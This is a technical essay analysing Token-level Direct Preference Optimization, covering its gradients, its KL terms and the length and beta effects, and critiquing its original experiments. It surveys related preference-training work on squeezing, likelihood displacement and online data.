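Suppose the chosen and rejected responses diverged at an earlier token, and the policy differs from the reference model at only one later position in each. In the chosen response, the token at that position is A, the reference distribution is (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), and the policy's is (0.4, 0.375, 0.225). In the rejected response, the token is B, the reference distribution is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), and the policy's is (0.85, 0.05, 0.1).

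DPO's direction for the rejected position is −e_B + π_θ:

(0, −1, 0) + (0.85, 0.05, 0.10) = (0.85, −0.95, 0.10).

TDPO2 with α = 0.5 uses the average of the two models' distributions, (0.725, 0.175, 0.10), which gives (0.725, −0.825, 0.10). It pushes B down less and A up less.

For the margins, the chosen token's log-ratio is log(0.4/0.2) = 0.693 and the rejected token's is log(0.05/0.3) = −1.792. The forward KL is 0.092 nats at the chosen position and 0.329 at the rejected one. With β = 0.1,

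u = 0.1 × (0.693 + 1.792) = 0.248

δ = 0.1 × (0.329 − 0.092) = 0.024.

| | Chosen direction | Rejected direction | Full margin m | Weight σ(−m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | (0.60, −0.375, −0.225) | (0.85, −0.95, 0.10) | 0.248 | 0.438 |
| TDPO1 | (0.80, −0.50, −0.30) | (0.60, −0.70, 0.10) | 0.225 | 0.444 |
| TDPO2, α = 0.5 | (0.60, −0.375, −0.225) | (0.725, −0.825, 0.10) | 0.237 | 0.441 |

The weights differ by little more than 1%, so the KL terms affect the gradient here almost entirely by changing its direction. The extra weight that Zeng and colleagues describe matters only when the two sequential KLs differ by many nats. At β = 0.1, a difference of 10 nats changes TDPO1's margin by 1.

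At the rejected position, TDPO2 slows the policy's divergence from the reference but does not reverse it. Moving the logits along a direction g changes the forward KL at a rate of (π_θ − π_ref) · g. This rate is 0.45 for DPO, 0.39 for TDPO2 and 0.33 for TDPO1, so the KL keeps growing under all three. A token gains probability only if its component of g exceeds the average component, weighted by the policy's probabilities. Under DPO that average is 0.685, so C loses probability even though its component is +0.10, and A gains all the probability that B and C lose. The same happens under TDPO2, about 17% more slowly. This is a small example of the squeezing effect, in which DPO concentrates probability on the most likely output.

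The split between weight and direction also distinguishes TDPO from the similar-looking method in *AlphaDPO* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024). *AlphaDPO* treats TDPO's δ as a target that the DPO margin must exceed, with a separate target for each pair. Its own loss also has such a target, but applies a stop-gradient to all of it, so the target can change a pair's weight but not the direction of its update.

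A lemma connects the two methods by approximating each sequential KL as minus the response's log-ratio. When the probability of a chosen response has risen, this approximation is negative, but a KL divergence cannot be negative. The approximation also makes δ equal to u, so TDPO1's margin would be zero for every pair and the model would learn nothing from the loss. In the example, δ is about a tenth of u. The approximation holds on average for responses sampled from the reference model, but TDPO1 uses the difference between a particular response and that average.

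### The role of α

α controls how the push on a rejected token changes as the policy moves. Below 1, the push grows as the token becomes less probable, as in DPO but more slowly. At α = 1 it is constant, as in TDPO1. Above 1 it shrinks, and it can reach zero.

Setting TDPO2's rejected direction to zero and solving for the policy gives

π_θ(y) = (α π_ref(y) − 1) / (α − 1).

This resting point is valid only if α is above 1 and the reference model's probability for the token is above 1/α. At α = 5, the loss stops lowering B's probability once it has fallen from 0.3 to 0.125. For a token with a reference probability of 0.9, the resting point is 0.7 even at α = 1.5. Many tokens in ordinary text are this predictable, which may help explain why Zeng and colleagues found the reward harder to optimize at higher values of α.

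At the default α = 0.5, the KL terms set no lower limit on any token's probability. As a rejected token's probability approaches zero, each further nat of reduction adds β to the DPO margin and subtracts αβπ_ref(y) through the KL term. For B, the amount subtracted is 15% of the gain. The forward KL grows without limit as a token's probability approaches zero, but the DPO margin does too, and it always grows at least twice as fast as the KL penalty.

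In the worked example, α would have to exceed 3.6 before the rejected position's own update reduced its KL. This calculation assumes that each position's logits can change independently. In a real network, all positions share the same weights, so an update for one token also changes the distributions at others, and the KL on a response can rise or fall for reasons that can't be seen by looking at any single position.

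A smaller α can still greatly change the gradient for tokens other than the rejected one. If the policy had reached (0.94, 0.05, 0.01) at the rejected position, DPO would push C's logit up by 0.01, while TDPO2 would push it up by 0.055 because the reference model still gives C a probability of 0.1.

### The KL term fades as the model fits a pair

The KL terms sit inside the sigmoid, so the weight σ(−m) multiplies their gradient too. The weight is 0.5 at the start of training, 0.047 at a margin of 3, and 0.007 at a margin of 5. Once a pair's margin is large, TDPO2 barely restrains the rejected response's divergence, and updates for other pairs can increase it further. The KL penalty in RLHF has no such weight, so it applies no matter how high the reward is.

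A large enough KL difference will lower the margin and restore the gradient weight. At the default settings, however, the rejected response's sequential KL would have to exceed the chosen one's by 100 nats to offset a DPO margin of 5, an average of half a nat per token over 200 tokens.

The pull is also absent at the start of training, when the policy equals the reference model and π_θ − π_ref is zero, so DPO, TDPO1 and TDPO2 take the same first step. The KL terms therefore have the most influence in the middle of training, after the policy has moved away from the reference model and before it has fitted the pair.

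One derived method, *CHiP* (Fu, Huangfu et al., 2025), takes the KL difference out of the sigmoid when training models that read images as well as text. It adds γ times the KL difference to a DPO loss, with a stop-gradient on the chosen response's KL. At the paper's settings of β = 0.5 and γ = 0.1, the rejected response's KL has a fixed coefficient of 0.05, whether or not the model has already fitted the pair. But the sign in the printed formula is the opposite of TDPO2's. Minimizing that formula would increase the divergence on rejected responses without limit, so the method as written does not test TDPO2's restraint on that divergence outside the sigmoid.

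### TDPO2 is not a likelihood

The TDPO1 loss is the negative log-likelihood of the recorded choices under a preference model that follows from its objective. This is not true of TDPO2, for two reasons. When α is not 1, the score no longer matches the derived identity between rewards and policies. The stop-gradient also means that the updates do not, in general, follow the gradient of any loss function, because the chosen response's KL changes the size of the update but has no matching term in its direction.

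The consequence is easiest to see where the model has nothing left to learn. Suppose people prefer y_1 to y_2 with probability p, and the model predicts exactly p. Under TDPO1, the updates from the two possible labels cancel on average. Under TDPO2 they don't, because the KL of whichever response lost always carries a gradient and the winner's never does. The average update is then

−p(1 − p) αβ ∇[D(x, y_1; π_ref || π_θ) + D(x, y_2; π_ref || π_θ)],

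which reduces the divergence on both responses. So on noisy preferences TDPO2 contains an actual forward KL penalty, which TDPO1 lacks. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when people are evenly split and 0.09 when they agree 90% of the time. TDPO2 therefore settles closer to the reference model than the data alone would imply, most of all where preferences are uncertain. Most datasets label each pair only once, so the averaging has to happen across similar pairs. A model that memorizes its training labels can make the weight of every pair small, and the penalty then disappears.

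*GAW-PO* (2026) similarly concedes that its own loss, which multiplies the DPO gradient of each rejected token by a separate weight, is "a contrastive surrogate" and not the exact counterpart of a KL-constrained objective. It places TDPO in the same family of methods, which give up this exactness for finer credit assignment. That description fits TDPO2 fully but TDPO1 only partly, because TDPO1 keeps an exact token-level derivation. *GAW-PO* only rescales a rejected token's gradient, whereas TDPO2 changes its direction.

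### Longer responses have larger KL sums

The sequential KL is a sum of non-negative terms, one per position, so it cannot shrink as a response gets longer. Suppose the policy has diverged by 0.05 nats per token on both responses, and the chosen one has 200 tokens while the rejected one has 100. The sums are 10 and 5 nats, and δ is −0.5 at β = 0.1. TDPO1 then raises the margin because the chosen response has the larger sum, although the policy has moved equally far per token on both. If the lengths were swapped, δ would be +0.5. The KL difference is zero only when the sums are equal, so when the chosen response is twice as long, the policy must diverge twice as much per token on the rejected one.

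DPO's log-ratios already make it sensitive to response length. In *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) argue that a chosen response with many more tokens than the rejected one inflates the implicit reward, and that a shorter one deflates it. They trained a 13-billion-parameter model on each of two 27,000-pair subsets of UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-judged preferences. DPO's average score on five benchmarks was 50.99 when the chosen response was always longer and 40.59 when it was always shorter, with the instruction-following score dropping from 37.89 to 6.00.

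The two subsets could differ in more than length, but a second comparison uses the same data. Lu and colleagues' method, SamPO, randomly samples the same number of tokens from both responses before adding up their log-ratios. The model trained this way on the subset with shorter chosen responses scored 49.73. Much of the collapse therefore came from how DPO adds up log-ratios across tokens. Lu and colleagues also tried averaging the log-ratios over tokens and rescaling by the mean length of the two responses. This scored 52.40 on the full dataset, compared with 52.99 for sampling.

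Lu and colleagues applied these corrections to log-ratios, not to TDPO's KL sums. Extending them to the KL terms would be simple but would invalidate the derivation, because TDPO1's score equals a difference in reward only when it sums over every position of a response. The dependence on length is correct for a policy that has reached TDPO1's target. It becomes a problem during training, when the KL sums reflect however the policy has changed so far and the longer response accumulates more KL.

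### β and the size of the updates

β multiplies everything inside the sigmoid, so it scales the preference push and the KL pull by the same amount. Zeng and colleagues describe β as controlling how far the policy moves from the reference model and α as controlling the balance between the two responses. At a given policy, only α changes the direction of a pair's update. β changes its size, and also how soon the weight σ(−m) fades.

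Kruzhilov's analysis of how β scales the gradient also covers TDPO. If the full TDPO margin is written as βM, the derivative of the loss with respect to M is −βσ(−βM), as in DPO, and equals −β/2 at the start of training. In Kruzhilov's DPO runs, the initial gradient divided by β stayed constant to within about 2% over a 20-fold range of β.

Suppose training effectively stops once this derivative is smaller than some tolerance τ. The margin it reaches is then

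M = (1/β) log(β/τ − 1).

If β is below 2τ, the initial gradient is too small to move the policy. The margin is largest at β ≈ 4.6τ and declines beyond that. In Kruzhilov's runs with plain gradient descent, τ was about 0.0006, so the peak is just below β = 0.003. The formula also applies to TDPO because the derivative is the same, but the experiments covered only DPO and a rescaled version of it. In TDPO, M also includes the KL difference, so the same M can correspond to a different distance from the reference model than in DPO.

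Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, which cancels the factor β unless β is extremely small. Kruzhilov estimates that at the start of one run with a four-billion-parameter model, β would have had to fall to about 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ to halve the updates. Zeng and colleagues used β = 0.1 and RMSprop, which performs the same division, so the size of their updates probably depended little on β.

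Loss curves are also a poor guide to how far a policy has moved. The loss depends only on the product βM, so a run with twice the β and half the M has the same loss. Kruzhilov trained DPO with β = 0.01, and again with β = 0.02 and half the learning rate. The validation losses were nearly identical, but the KL from the reference model differed by a factor of about three, and win rates on AlpacaEval 2, an automated test of response quality, differed by about 14 percentage points. TDPO losses at different values of β have the same problem, and changing α adds another because it changes the weight of the KL difference in the margin. Comparing TDPO with DPO therefore requires measuring divergence and response quality directly.

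## The original experiments

Zeng and colleagues presented TDPO at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2024. They tested it on three tasks: continuing film reviews in a positive tone, answering single questions from the Anthropic dataset, and MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions with GPT-4 as the judge. They used GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model with 774 million parameters, and the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia, both small even for 2024. By default, they trained with α = 0.5, β = 0.1, a batch size of 64 and a learning rate that rose to 5 × 10⁻⁶ over the first 150 steps.

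### Sequential KL on film reviews

The model continues the opening of a film review from the IMDb dataset, and a pretrained sentiment classifier scores the result. This score is the reward, so an experimenter can plot reward directly against divergence. Zeng and colleagues used a public GPT-2 Large checkpoint, already fine-tuned on IMDb, as the reference model and trained DPO, TDPO1 and several versions of TDPO2 from it. IMDb has sentiment labels but no preference pairs, and they do not explain how they built the pairs.

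Under DPO, the sequential KL grew much faster on rejected responses than on chosen ones, and the gap widened during training. This drift motivated TDPO. Zeng and colleagues suspect that DPO's reverse KL constraint is responsible. The drift is at least consistent with the description of DPO in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual for a widely used training library, which says that DPO typically works by making rejected responses less likely rather than chosen ones more likely.

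The two TDPO losses changed the curves as expected from their gradients. TDPO1 rewards divergence on the chosen response, and its sequential KL there tended to rise, so it controlled divergence less tightly than TDPO2. TDPO2 blocks that reward and kept the sequential KL of the chosen and rejected responses closer together. Raising α tightened the control further.

These curves are plotted against training steps, which makes them hard to interpret. Suppose DPO reaches a sequential KL of 10 nats on chosen responses and 20 on rejected ones after 1,000 steps. A method that learns in the same way but half as fast might be at 5 and 10. Its gap would be half as large, although the rejected responses would still have diverged twice as much as the chosen ones. TDPO2 may well learn more slowly, since Zeng and colleagues report that a larger α affects both the speed and the difficulty of optimization.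 They don't compare the gaps at equal reward or compare the ratio of the two KLs, either of which would separate better balance from slower training.

The paper also leaves unclear which KL some of its curves plot. The opening example of DPO's drift and a set of extra plots in the appendix use forward KL. The caption for the main comparison of the methods also gives the formula for forward KL. But Zeng and colleagues introduce the appendix plots as additional ones for forward KL, which would be redundant if the main plots already showed it. They also want the main comparison to measure how well each method optimizes reward under a KL constraint, and the KL in that objective is reverse. The most likely explanation is that the main plots show reverse KL and the caption has the wrong formula.

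TDPO's loss contains the forward KL, so a smaller gap in forward KL mostly confirms that training optimized the loss. A smaller gap in reverse KL would be somewhat stronger evidence, because the added terms do not act on it directly, but neither result would show that the model's answers had improved.

### Balance and total divergence

Balance between the two responses and low total divergence are separate outcomes. A policy is balanced if its sequential KL is about the same on the chosen response as on the rejected one. It has a low total divergence if both values are small. Three hypothetical policies show how these can come apart:

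| Policy | KL on chosen response | KL on rejected response | Gap | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 25 | 15 | 35 |
| B | 10 | 12 | 2 | 22 |
| C | 23 | 25 | 2 | 48 |

B and C are equally balanced, and both are far more balanced than A. But B is closer to the reference model than A is, while C is farther away. TDPO1 can lower its loss by moving toward C, but the stop-gradient in TDPO2 prevents this.

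The plot of the gap shows the absolute difference in KL between the chosen and rejected responses, so it supports only a claim about balance. The separate curves for the two responses show which one diverged further, and they also support the claim that TDPO2 restrains divergence instead of evening it out at a higher level. Zeng and colleagues treat balance and restraint as one outcome when they say that TDPO2's more balanced KL contributes to its better trade-off between reward and divergence. Their runs showed both together, but a method could have either without the other.

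Zeng and colleagues' evidence on total divergence is a reward-KL frontier, which plots average reward against average sequential KL from the reference model. A method has a better frontier if it achieves higher reward at the same KL. They evaluated each policy every 100 training steps until it converged. They found that both versions of TDPO had better frontiers than DPO, reaching higher rewards while KL stayed low, and that TDPO2 had a better frontier than TDPO1.

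The frontier is the most relevant of the IMDb results because it compares the methods at equal divergence, so it does not depend on how fast each one learns. However, it is weak evidence of what DPO could achieve at its best. The only β reported for DPO is 0.1, so its curve appears to follow a single setting through training. A policy halfway through a run at β = 0.1 may be worse than one that has converged at a higher β with the same KL. If the frontier does plot reverse KL, no policy can beat DPO's target at the same KL. TDPO's lead would then reflect how far DPO's training fell short of that target, and a different β or learning rate might have closed part of the gap.

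TDPO2 also had more chances than DPO to do well. Zeng and colleagues ran it with α at 1, 1.5, 2 and 5, and found that the higher values made the reward difficult to optimize. This is expected from the gradient, because above α = 1 the loss can stop pushing a rejected token down early. Zeng and colleagues then set α to 0.5, lower than any value they had tested, for the rest of the paper. DPO has no α, so the equivalent would have been a search over β.

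In the run with α = 1, TDPO2 differs from TDPO1 only in the stop-gradient, so comparing the two would isolate its effect. The later experiments set α = 0.5 for TDPO2, so there it differs from TDPO1 in two ways.

### Divergence on text the model did not write

The curves for chosen and rejected responses show divergence along responses from the training or test data, not along responses the trained model would write. Training also steers the model away from the rejected responses. Suppose the trained policy differs from the reference model only after a certain opening phrase, by 2 nats, and uses that phrase in 1% of its answers. A rejected response with this opening has a sequential KL of 2 nats, but the same difference adds only 0.02 nats to the policy's average reverse KL because the policy rarely uses the phrase.

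So a large KL on rejected responses may have little effect on the model's output. It could still matter if the distortion spreads to other contexts through the shared weights, but the IMDb curves do not measure this effect. Conversely, a policy may stay close to the reference model along both recorded responses but diverge from it on answers that the dataset does not contain.

The frontier may avoid this problem. Its rewards must come from text that the policy generated, because the classifier needs a continuation to score. Zeng and colleagues do not say whether they measured the KL on the same text. If they did, and if it is reverse KL, the average is an unbiased estimate of the policy's divergence from the reference model. If they measured it on the preference data, the frontier combines rewards for one set of texts with divergence on another.

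"Token-level Direct Preference Optimization" reports no diversity measure on IMDb. Its claim that TDPO balances alignment and diversity on that dataset relies on KL as a proxy for diversity, and a sentiment classifier can repeatedly reward the same few phrases of praise.

### Accuracy and entropy on dialogue

The experiment on the Anthropic Helpful and Harmless dataset measures diversity directly. Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia on the chosen responses to make a reference model, then trained four methods from it. Besides DPO and the two versions of TDPO, they included f-DPO from Wang and colleagues' *Beyond Reverse KL*. That method replaces the reverse KL in the RLHF objective with another divergence, here the forward KL, but still works with whole responses. Their results on the test set were:

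| Method | Accuracy (%) | Predictive entropy |
|---|---|---|
| f-DPO with forward KL | 54.71 | 4.708 |
| DPO | 59.43 | 3.196 |
| TDPO1 | 60.08 | 4.727 |
| TDPO2 | 67.33 | 4.915 |

Forward-KL f-DPO shows the expected trade-off. Its entropy is 1.5 units higher than DPO's, but its accuracy is 4.7 points lower. Both versions of TDPO have higher entropy than DPO without losing accuracy. TDPO2 is the best on both measures, with accuracy 7.9 points higher than DPO's and entropy 1.72 units higher.

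TDPO1 achieves 89% of TDPO2's gain in entropy over DPO, but only 8% of its gain in accuracy. TDPO2 both adds the stop-gradient and lowers α, so the table cannot show which change is responsible for the remaining 92% of the accuracy gain.

The pattern does not fit well with the idea that balance protects diversity. TDPO1 controlled the divergence less well than TDPO2 on IMDb, so if balance preserved diversity, one would expect TDPO1's entropy to be well below TDPO2's, but it is only 0.19 lower. The comparison is loose because the balance figures come from GPT-2 Large on film reviews and the entropy figures from Pythia on dialogue. Zeng and colleagues do not report sequential KL on the dialogue data, so they never report both balance and diversity for the same model.

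The meaning of "accuracy" is also uncertain. Zeng and colleagues say that they used automatic metrics for the trade-off between alignment and diversity, and GPT-4 for the comparison with human preferences. Without GPT-4 or another judge, they could not have determined whether the model's answers were better than the chosen ones, which supports the reading that accuracy here means ranking accuracy.

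Even then, TDPO's scores could include or omit the sequential forward KL, and the two choices can rank a pair differently. Zeng and colleagues do not say which they used. If they included it, some of the 7.9-point gain could come from the change in scoring rule rather than a better policy. Higher ranking accuracy also does not necessarily mean better answers, as Razin and colleagues showed with their graph-tour model.

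Each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 0.55 points if it covers 8,000 test pairs, or 1.5 points if it covers 1,000. In either case, sampling error could explain TDPO1's 0.65-point lead over DPO, but probably not TDPO2's 7.9-point lead. This calculation ignores differences between training runs.

The entropy values are difficult to interpret on their own. They come from 25 sampled responses, but TDPO2's 4.915 is too high to be the entropy of a simple tally of those responses, which is at most 3.22 nats, or 4.64 bits. If the values were in nats per token, 4.915 would mean that the model was as uncertain at every step as if it were picking among 136 equally likely tokens, much more than is usual for fluent text. The values can be used to rank the methods, but not to judge how much they differ.

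The table also has no row for the reference model, so readers can't tell at what point higher entropy stops being an improvement. If the reference model's entropy were about 5, TDPO2 would have preserved nearly all of its diversity, while DPO would have lost a good deal. If it were about 3.2, DPO would have lost none, and TDPO would have made the output more random than the reference model's.

The table gives only one point on each method's trade-off curve between accuracy and entropy, because Zeng and colleagues do not report results at other values of β. A higher β brings DPO's target closer to the reference model, so it might have recovered some entropy, with or without a loss of accuracy. The same β also does not constrain every method equally. On pairs where people disagree, TDPO2 has an additional pull toward the reference model, so at β = 0.1 it may be more tightly constrained than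 DPO. Sampling settings also affect the comparison, because raising the temperature makes any model's responses more varied. TDPO2 beat DPO on both measures at the default settings, but the table does not show that it would beat a DPO model with the same entropy.

### GPT-4 as the judge

Zeng and colleagues then had GPT-4 compare the Pythia models' answers with the chosen responses in the test set. DPO, TDPO1 and TDPO2 all did better than the model with only supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and each won at least 50% of the time at a sampling temperature of 0.75. Zeng and colleagues take this as evidence that both versions of TDPO align well with human preferences, but it is equally good evidence for DPO, which passed the same threshold. They claim no advantage over DPO on this test, which is a little surprising if TDPO2's lead of nearly 8 points in accuracy reflected better answers.

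The claim of better answers is based on MT-Bench, which has 80 questions in eight areas, such as writing, mathematical reasoning and the humanities. Each question has a follow-up, although the models were trained on single-turn dialogues. GPT-4 compared pairs of answers from five models: SFT, DPO, TDPO1, TDPO2 and one trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm common in RLHF. The models answered at a temperature of 0.7 with a limit of 512 new tokens. TDPO2 had the highest win rate.

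With 80 questions, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 5.6 points, so a modest lead could be due to chance. Zeng and colleagues point out that MT-Bench verdicts agree with human preferences more than 80% of the time, which makes GPT-4 a reasonable judge, but the sample is still small. They do not report the lengths of the answers, which would be worth checking because the KL sums depend strongly on length.

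The paper compares TDPO with PPO less than the abstract suggests. According to the abstract, TDPO "significantly improves the quality of generated responses" over both DPO and PPO-based methods, and the conclusion says it surpasses them in sentiment control and single-turn dialogue. But the IMDb experiment compares TDPO only with DPO, and the accuracy and entropy table has no PPO row. The comparison with PPO that the paper describes is on MT-Bench. The PPO model there was trained with an off-the-shelf reward model, and PPO results depend heavily on the quality of that model and on tuning, which the paper does not detail. The paper also reports no significance test.

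Zeng and colleagues attribute TDPO2's win rate to its control of the KL divergence. The experiment cannot test this explanation because it compares finished models without measuring their KL. A test would need models that differ in KL balance but are otherwise alike, for example in their total divergence from the reference model.

### Tuning and repeated runs

Zeng and colleagues report no error bars or results from multiple random seeds for any of the three experiments. This may not matter much for the IMDb curves, since the drift under DPO is large and the changes under TDPO are in the direction expected from the gradients. It matters more for the dialogue results, which consist of one number per method. They also do not say how many epochs they trained for on the dialogue data or how they chose the checkpoint to evaluate.

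GitHub user gracefulning's *Token-importance Direct Preference Optimization (TIDPO)* provides code for a 2025 method by a team that includes two of TDPO's creators, Ning Yang and Guoqing Liu. It adds token weights and a second loss to TDPO2, keeping α = 0.5 but setting β to 0.2. gracefulning warns that matching published results usually takes a search over β and other settings, and that runs can differ even with the same seed because of details such as the order of GPU calculations. If a loss built directly on TDPO2 is this sensitive, a comparison that reports only one β for each method is a weak basis for ranking them.

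Kruzhilov's DPO experiments suggest the same thing. Changing β and the learning rate moved the win rate by more than any accuracy gap in the dialogue table, although win rate and accuracy are different measures.

A stronger version of the dialogue experiment would train DPO and both forms of TDPO at several values of β, with a few seeds each, and measure sequential KL, entropy and win rate on the same models. It would also run TDPO2 at α = 1, to separate the effect of the stop-gradient from that of the weight on the KL difference. These runs could use the code that Zeng and colleagues released. They could also use gracefulning's code, since its main loss reduces to TDPO2 when all token weights are set to 1 and the second loss is switched off.

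## Tests of the two premises

Zeng and colleagues explain TDPO's results with two claims about the direction of KL divergence. They suspect that DPO's reverse KL constraint lets rejected responses drift away from the reference model, and they expect forward KL to keep the policy's answers diverse. Both claims are about preference training in general, so research on other methods can test them.

### The squeezing effect

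Ren and Sutherland (2024) show in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* that when a training step lowers the probability of a rejected token, most of the lost probability goes to whichever other token was already the most likely. They call this the squeezing effect. For a simple softmax classifier, they prove that the rejected label always loses probability and the most likely alternative always gains it. The remaining labels tend to lose probability as well, especially if the rejected label was already unlikely.

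Suppose four tokens have the probabilities in the first row below, and one update with a step size of 1 moves their logits in DPO's direction for a rejected token.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.090 | 0.010 |
| After rejecting B | 0.877 | 0.056 | 0.061 | 0.006 |
| After rejecting D | 0.803 | 0.139 | 0.056 | 0.002 |

If B is the rejected token, 82% of A's gain comes from B. When D is rejected instead, 92% of A's gain comes from B and C, although the training pair gave no evidence against either. Repeating such updates can move the policy far from the reference model at the positions of a rejected response, where Zeng and colleagues saw the sequential KL grow fastest.

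Ren and Sutherland looked for the effect in Pythia and Qwen models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. They trained on 5,000 preference pairs and tracked the log-probabilities of many kinds of response, including paraphrases of the chosen and rejected ones. Almost all of these log-probabilities fell during DPO. The exception was the sequence made of the model's most likely token at each position of the chosen response. Its average log-probability rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs. Ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen responses had raised the log-probability of those responses by less, from −130 to −90.

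They also tried a counterintuitive remedy: fine-tuning on both the chosen and the rejected responses before starting DPO. This makes the rejected responses more likely when DPO begins to push them down, so squeezing should be weaker. ChatGPT preferred this model's answers to the baseline's 47% of the time before DPO and 69% after four epochs. With Claude as the judge, the figure rose from 47% to 60%. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) uses the same reasoning to explain why DPO often works better on responses sampled from the model itself, which are seldom very unlikely under that model.

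Neither squeezing nor its remedy depends on the direction of KL. Squeezing occurs in a classifier with no reference model or KL term, and the remedy leaves the DPO loss unchanged.

### Likelihood displacement

DPO can also make chosen responses less probable while its loss keeps falling. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (*Unintentional Unalignment*, 2024) call this likelihood displacement and produced it with a single prompt and one-token answers. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03 at its lowest point, averaged over ten runs. Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" often sharply raised the probability of "Yes".

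They explain this by how a language model computes logits. Each token's logit is the inner product of a hidden vector, which represents the context, and the token's own vector. DPO moves the hidden vector along the difference between the chosen and rejected tokens' vectors. "No" and "Never" have similar vectors, so subtracting one from the other removes much of what they share, including their negative meaning. The tokens whose logits increase the most are those aligned with what remains, and these may have the opposite meaning.

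For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score from the hidden vectors of the two responses. They trained models on 512-pair subsets that differed in score, and subsets with higher scores consistently produced more displacement. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, which earlier work had proposed as a sign of displacement, did not predict it.

Displacement can be harmful. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs of its own answers, with the aim of making it refuse unsafe requests. In more than 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals. The model's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Training only on the 5% of pairs with the least similar answers prevented the drop.

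The theory covers any loss that is a convex function of the gap between the two log-probabilities and meets a mild condition on its slope. The reference model appears only as a constant inside that function, so the mechanism does not depend on a KL constraint. However, TDPO's loss also depends on the full next-token distributions, so the theorem does not show whether TDPO would prevent displacement.

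SimPO, a variant of DPO that has no reference model, provides more direct evidence. Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, found displacement with both DPO and SimPO. SimPO has no KL constraint in either direction, so a reverse KL constraint cannot be necessary for displacement. Displacement concerns the probability of the chosen response, whereas the drift that Zeng and colleagues reported concerns the sequential KL on the rejected response. But in Ren and Sutherland's account, lowering the probability of unlikely rejected tokens can cause both.

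### How rejected responses dominate the loss

A simpler explanation for the drift is that lowering the probability of the rejected response is enough to minimize the DPO loss. In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) show that the loss approaches zero as the rejected response's probability does, as long as the chosen response keeps some probability. They also emphasize that the gradient with respect to the rejected response's probability is proportional to one divided by that probability, so it grows without limit. This overstates the instability, because the model adjusts logits rather than probabilities. The softmax cancels that factor, so the gradient with respect to each rejected token's logit approaches a fixed size.

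BDPO limits the influence of rejected responses without a KL term. It replaces the policy's probability for the rejected response with a mixture, λ times the policy's probability plus 1 − λ times the reference model's. The rejected response can then add at most −β log(1 − λ) to the margin. With β = 0.1 and λ = 0.5, that is only 0.07, so the rest of the margin has to come from raising the chosen response's probability. For a single pair, if the loss never rises above its starting value, the chosen response keeps at least 1 − λ times its reference probability.

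Im and colleagues instead blame a lack of normalization. A softmax model's probabilities always add up to one, so the term here means that nothing in the DPO loss preserves the combined probability of the two responses. They add a penalty that keeps this combined probability near its starting value, using per-token averages so that long responses don't dominate. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the penalty raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 21.7% to 25.0%. DPO had lowered the average score on seven reasoning and knowledge benchmarks by 3.3 points, but with the penalty the average rose by 3.0.

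They also found that displacement comes largely from a few tokens. Under DPO, most token log-ratios lay between −2.5 and 2.5, but the lowest in a response was typically around −10. Forward KL is much more sensitive to some of these drops than to others, because it weights each token by its reference probability. A log-ratio of −10 contributes 5 nats to the KL sum if the token's reference probability is 0.5, but only 0.1 nats if it is 0.01.

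*Gradient-Gated DPO* recommends weakening the push on a rejected response only once it has become very unlikely, because many rejected responses still carry useful information before then. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that read images as well as text, similarly traces the problem to the unregulated gradient from rejected responses that the model already ranks correctly. TDPO2 mainly changes where the probability taken from rejected tokens goes, and barely weakens the push itself. For a token with a reference probability of 0.01 that the policy has reduced to 0.001, the push has a size of 0.999 under DPO and 0.995 under TDPO2 at α = 0.5.

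Weakening rejected responses too much could also remove a useful training signal. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates DPO's updates into a part from chosen responses and a part from rejected ones. On familiar data, the chosen part accounted for most of the model's movement toward its final behavior, and the rejected part had no clear effect. However, the rejected part shaped behavior on unfamiliar data later in training.

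### Coverage and the model's own samples

DPO evaluates its policy only on the responses in its dataset. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proves that a policy can fit those responses well and still be arbitrarily far from the reference model.

The construction for forward KL uses one rare response, with a reference probability of 1/n⁴. The policy's implicit reward is too high by n on this response and correct on all others. The mean squared error under the reference model is n² × 1/n⁴ = 1/n², which shrinks as n grows. But the policy's probabilities depend exponentially on the reward, so it puts almost all its probability on the rare response, and the forward KL grows roughly as n/β. With n = 10, β = 0.1 and true rewards between 0 and 1, the mean squared error is 0.01 but the forward KL is more than 80 nats.

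The reverse KL can be infinite if the reference model gives some response zero probability. Softmax models never assign exactly zero, but they can make a response so improbable that it never appears in the data. These worst cases show what the DPO loss permits, not what training usually finds. Both directions of KL fail because the data don't cover some of the responses the policy could produce. In RLHF, by contrast, the reverse KL at an exact optimum is below 2R/β if the learned rewards stay between −R and R.

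Song and colleagues therefore propose HyPO, which adds a reverse KL penalty to DPO and computes it on responses sampled from the current policy. They compared the two methods on summaries of Reddit posts, with three random seeds each:

| Model | Method | GPT-4 win rate (%) | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2 | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4 | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4 | 69.0 |
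| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5 | 49.0 |

HyPO's explicit reverse KL penalty cut the divergence by 40% on the smaller model and 29% on the larger one, and the win rate rose on both. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that reverse KL causes drift. It fits better with the idea that DPO enforces its reverse KL constraint too weakly because it never samples from the policy. However, Song and colleagues did not measure divergence on rejected responses, so the result does not bear directly on the curves that Zeng and colleagues plotted. Training with HyPO took four to five hours, compared with one to two for DPO.

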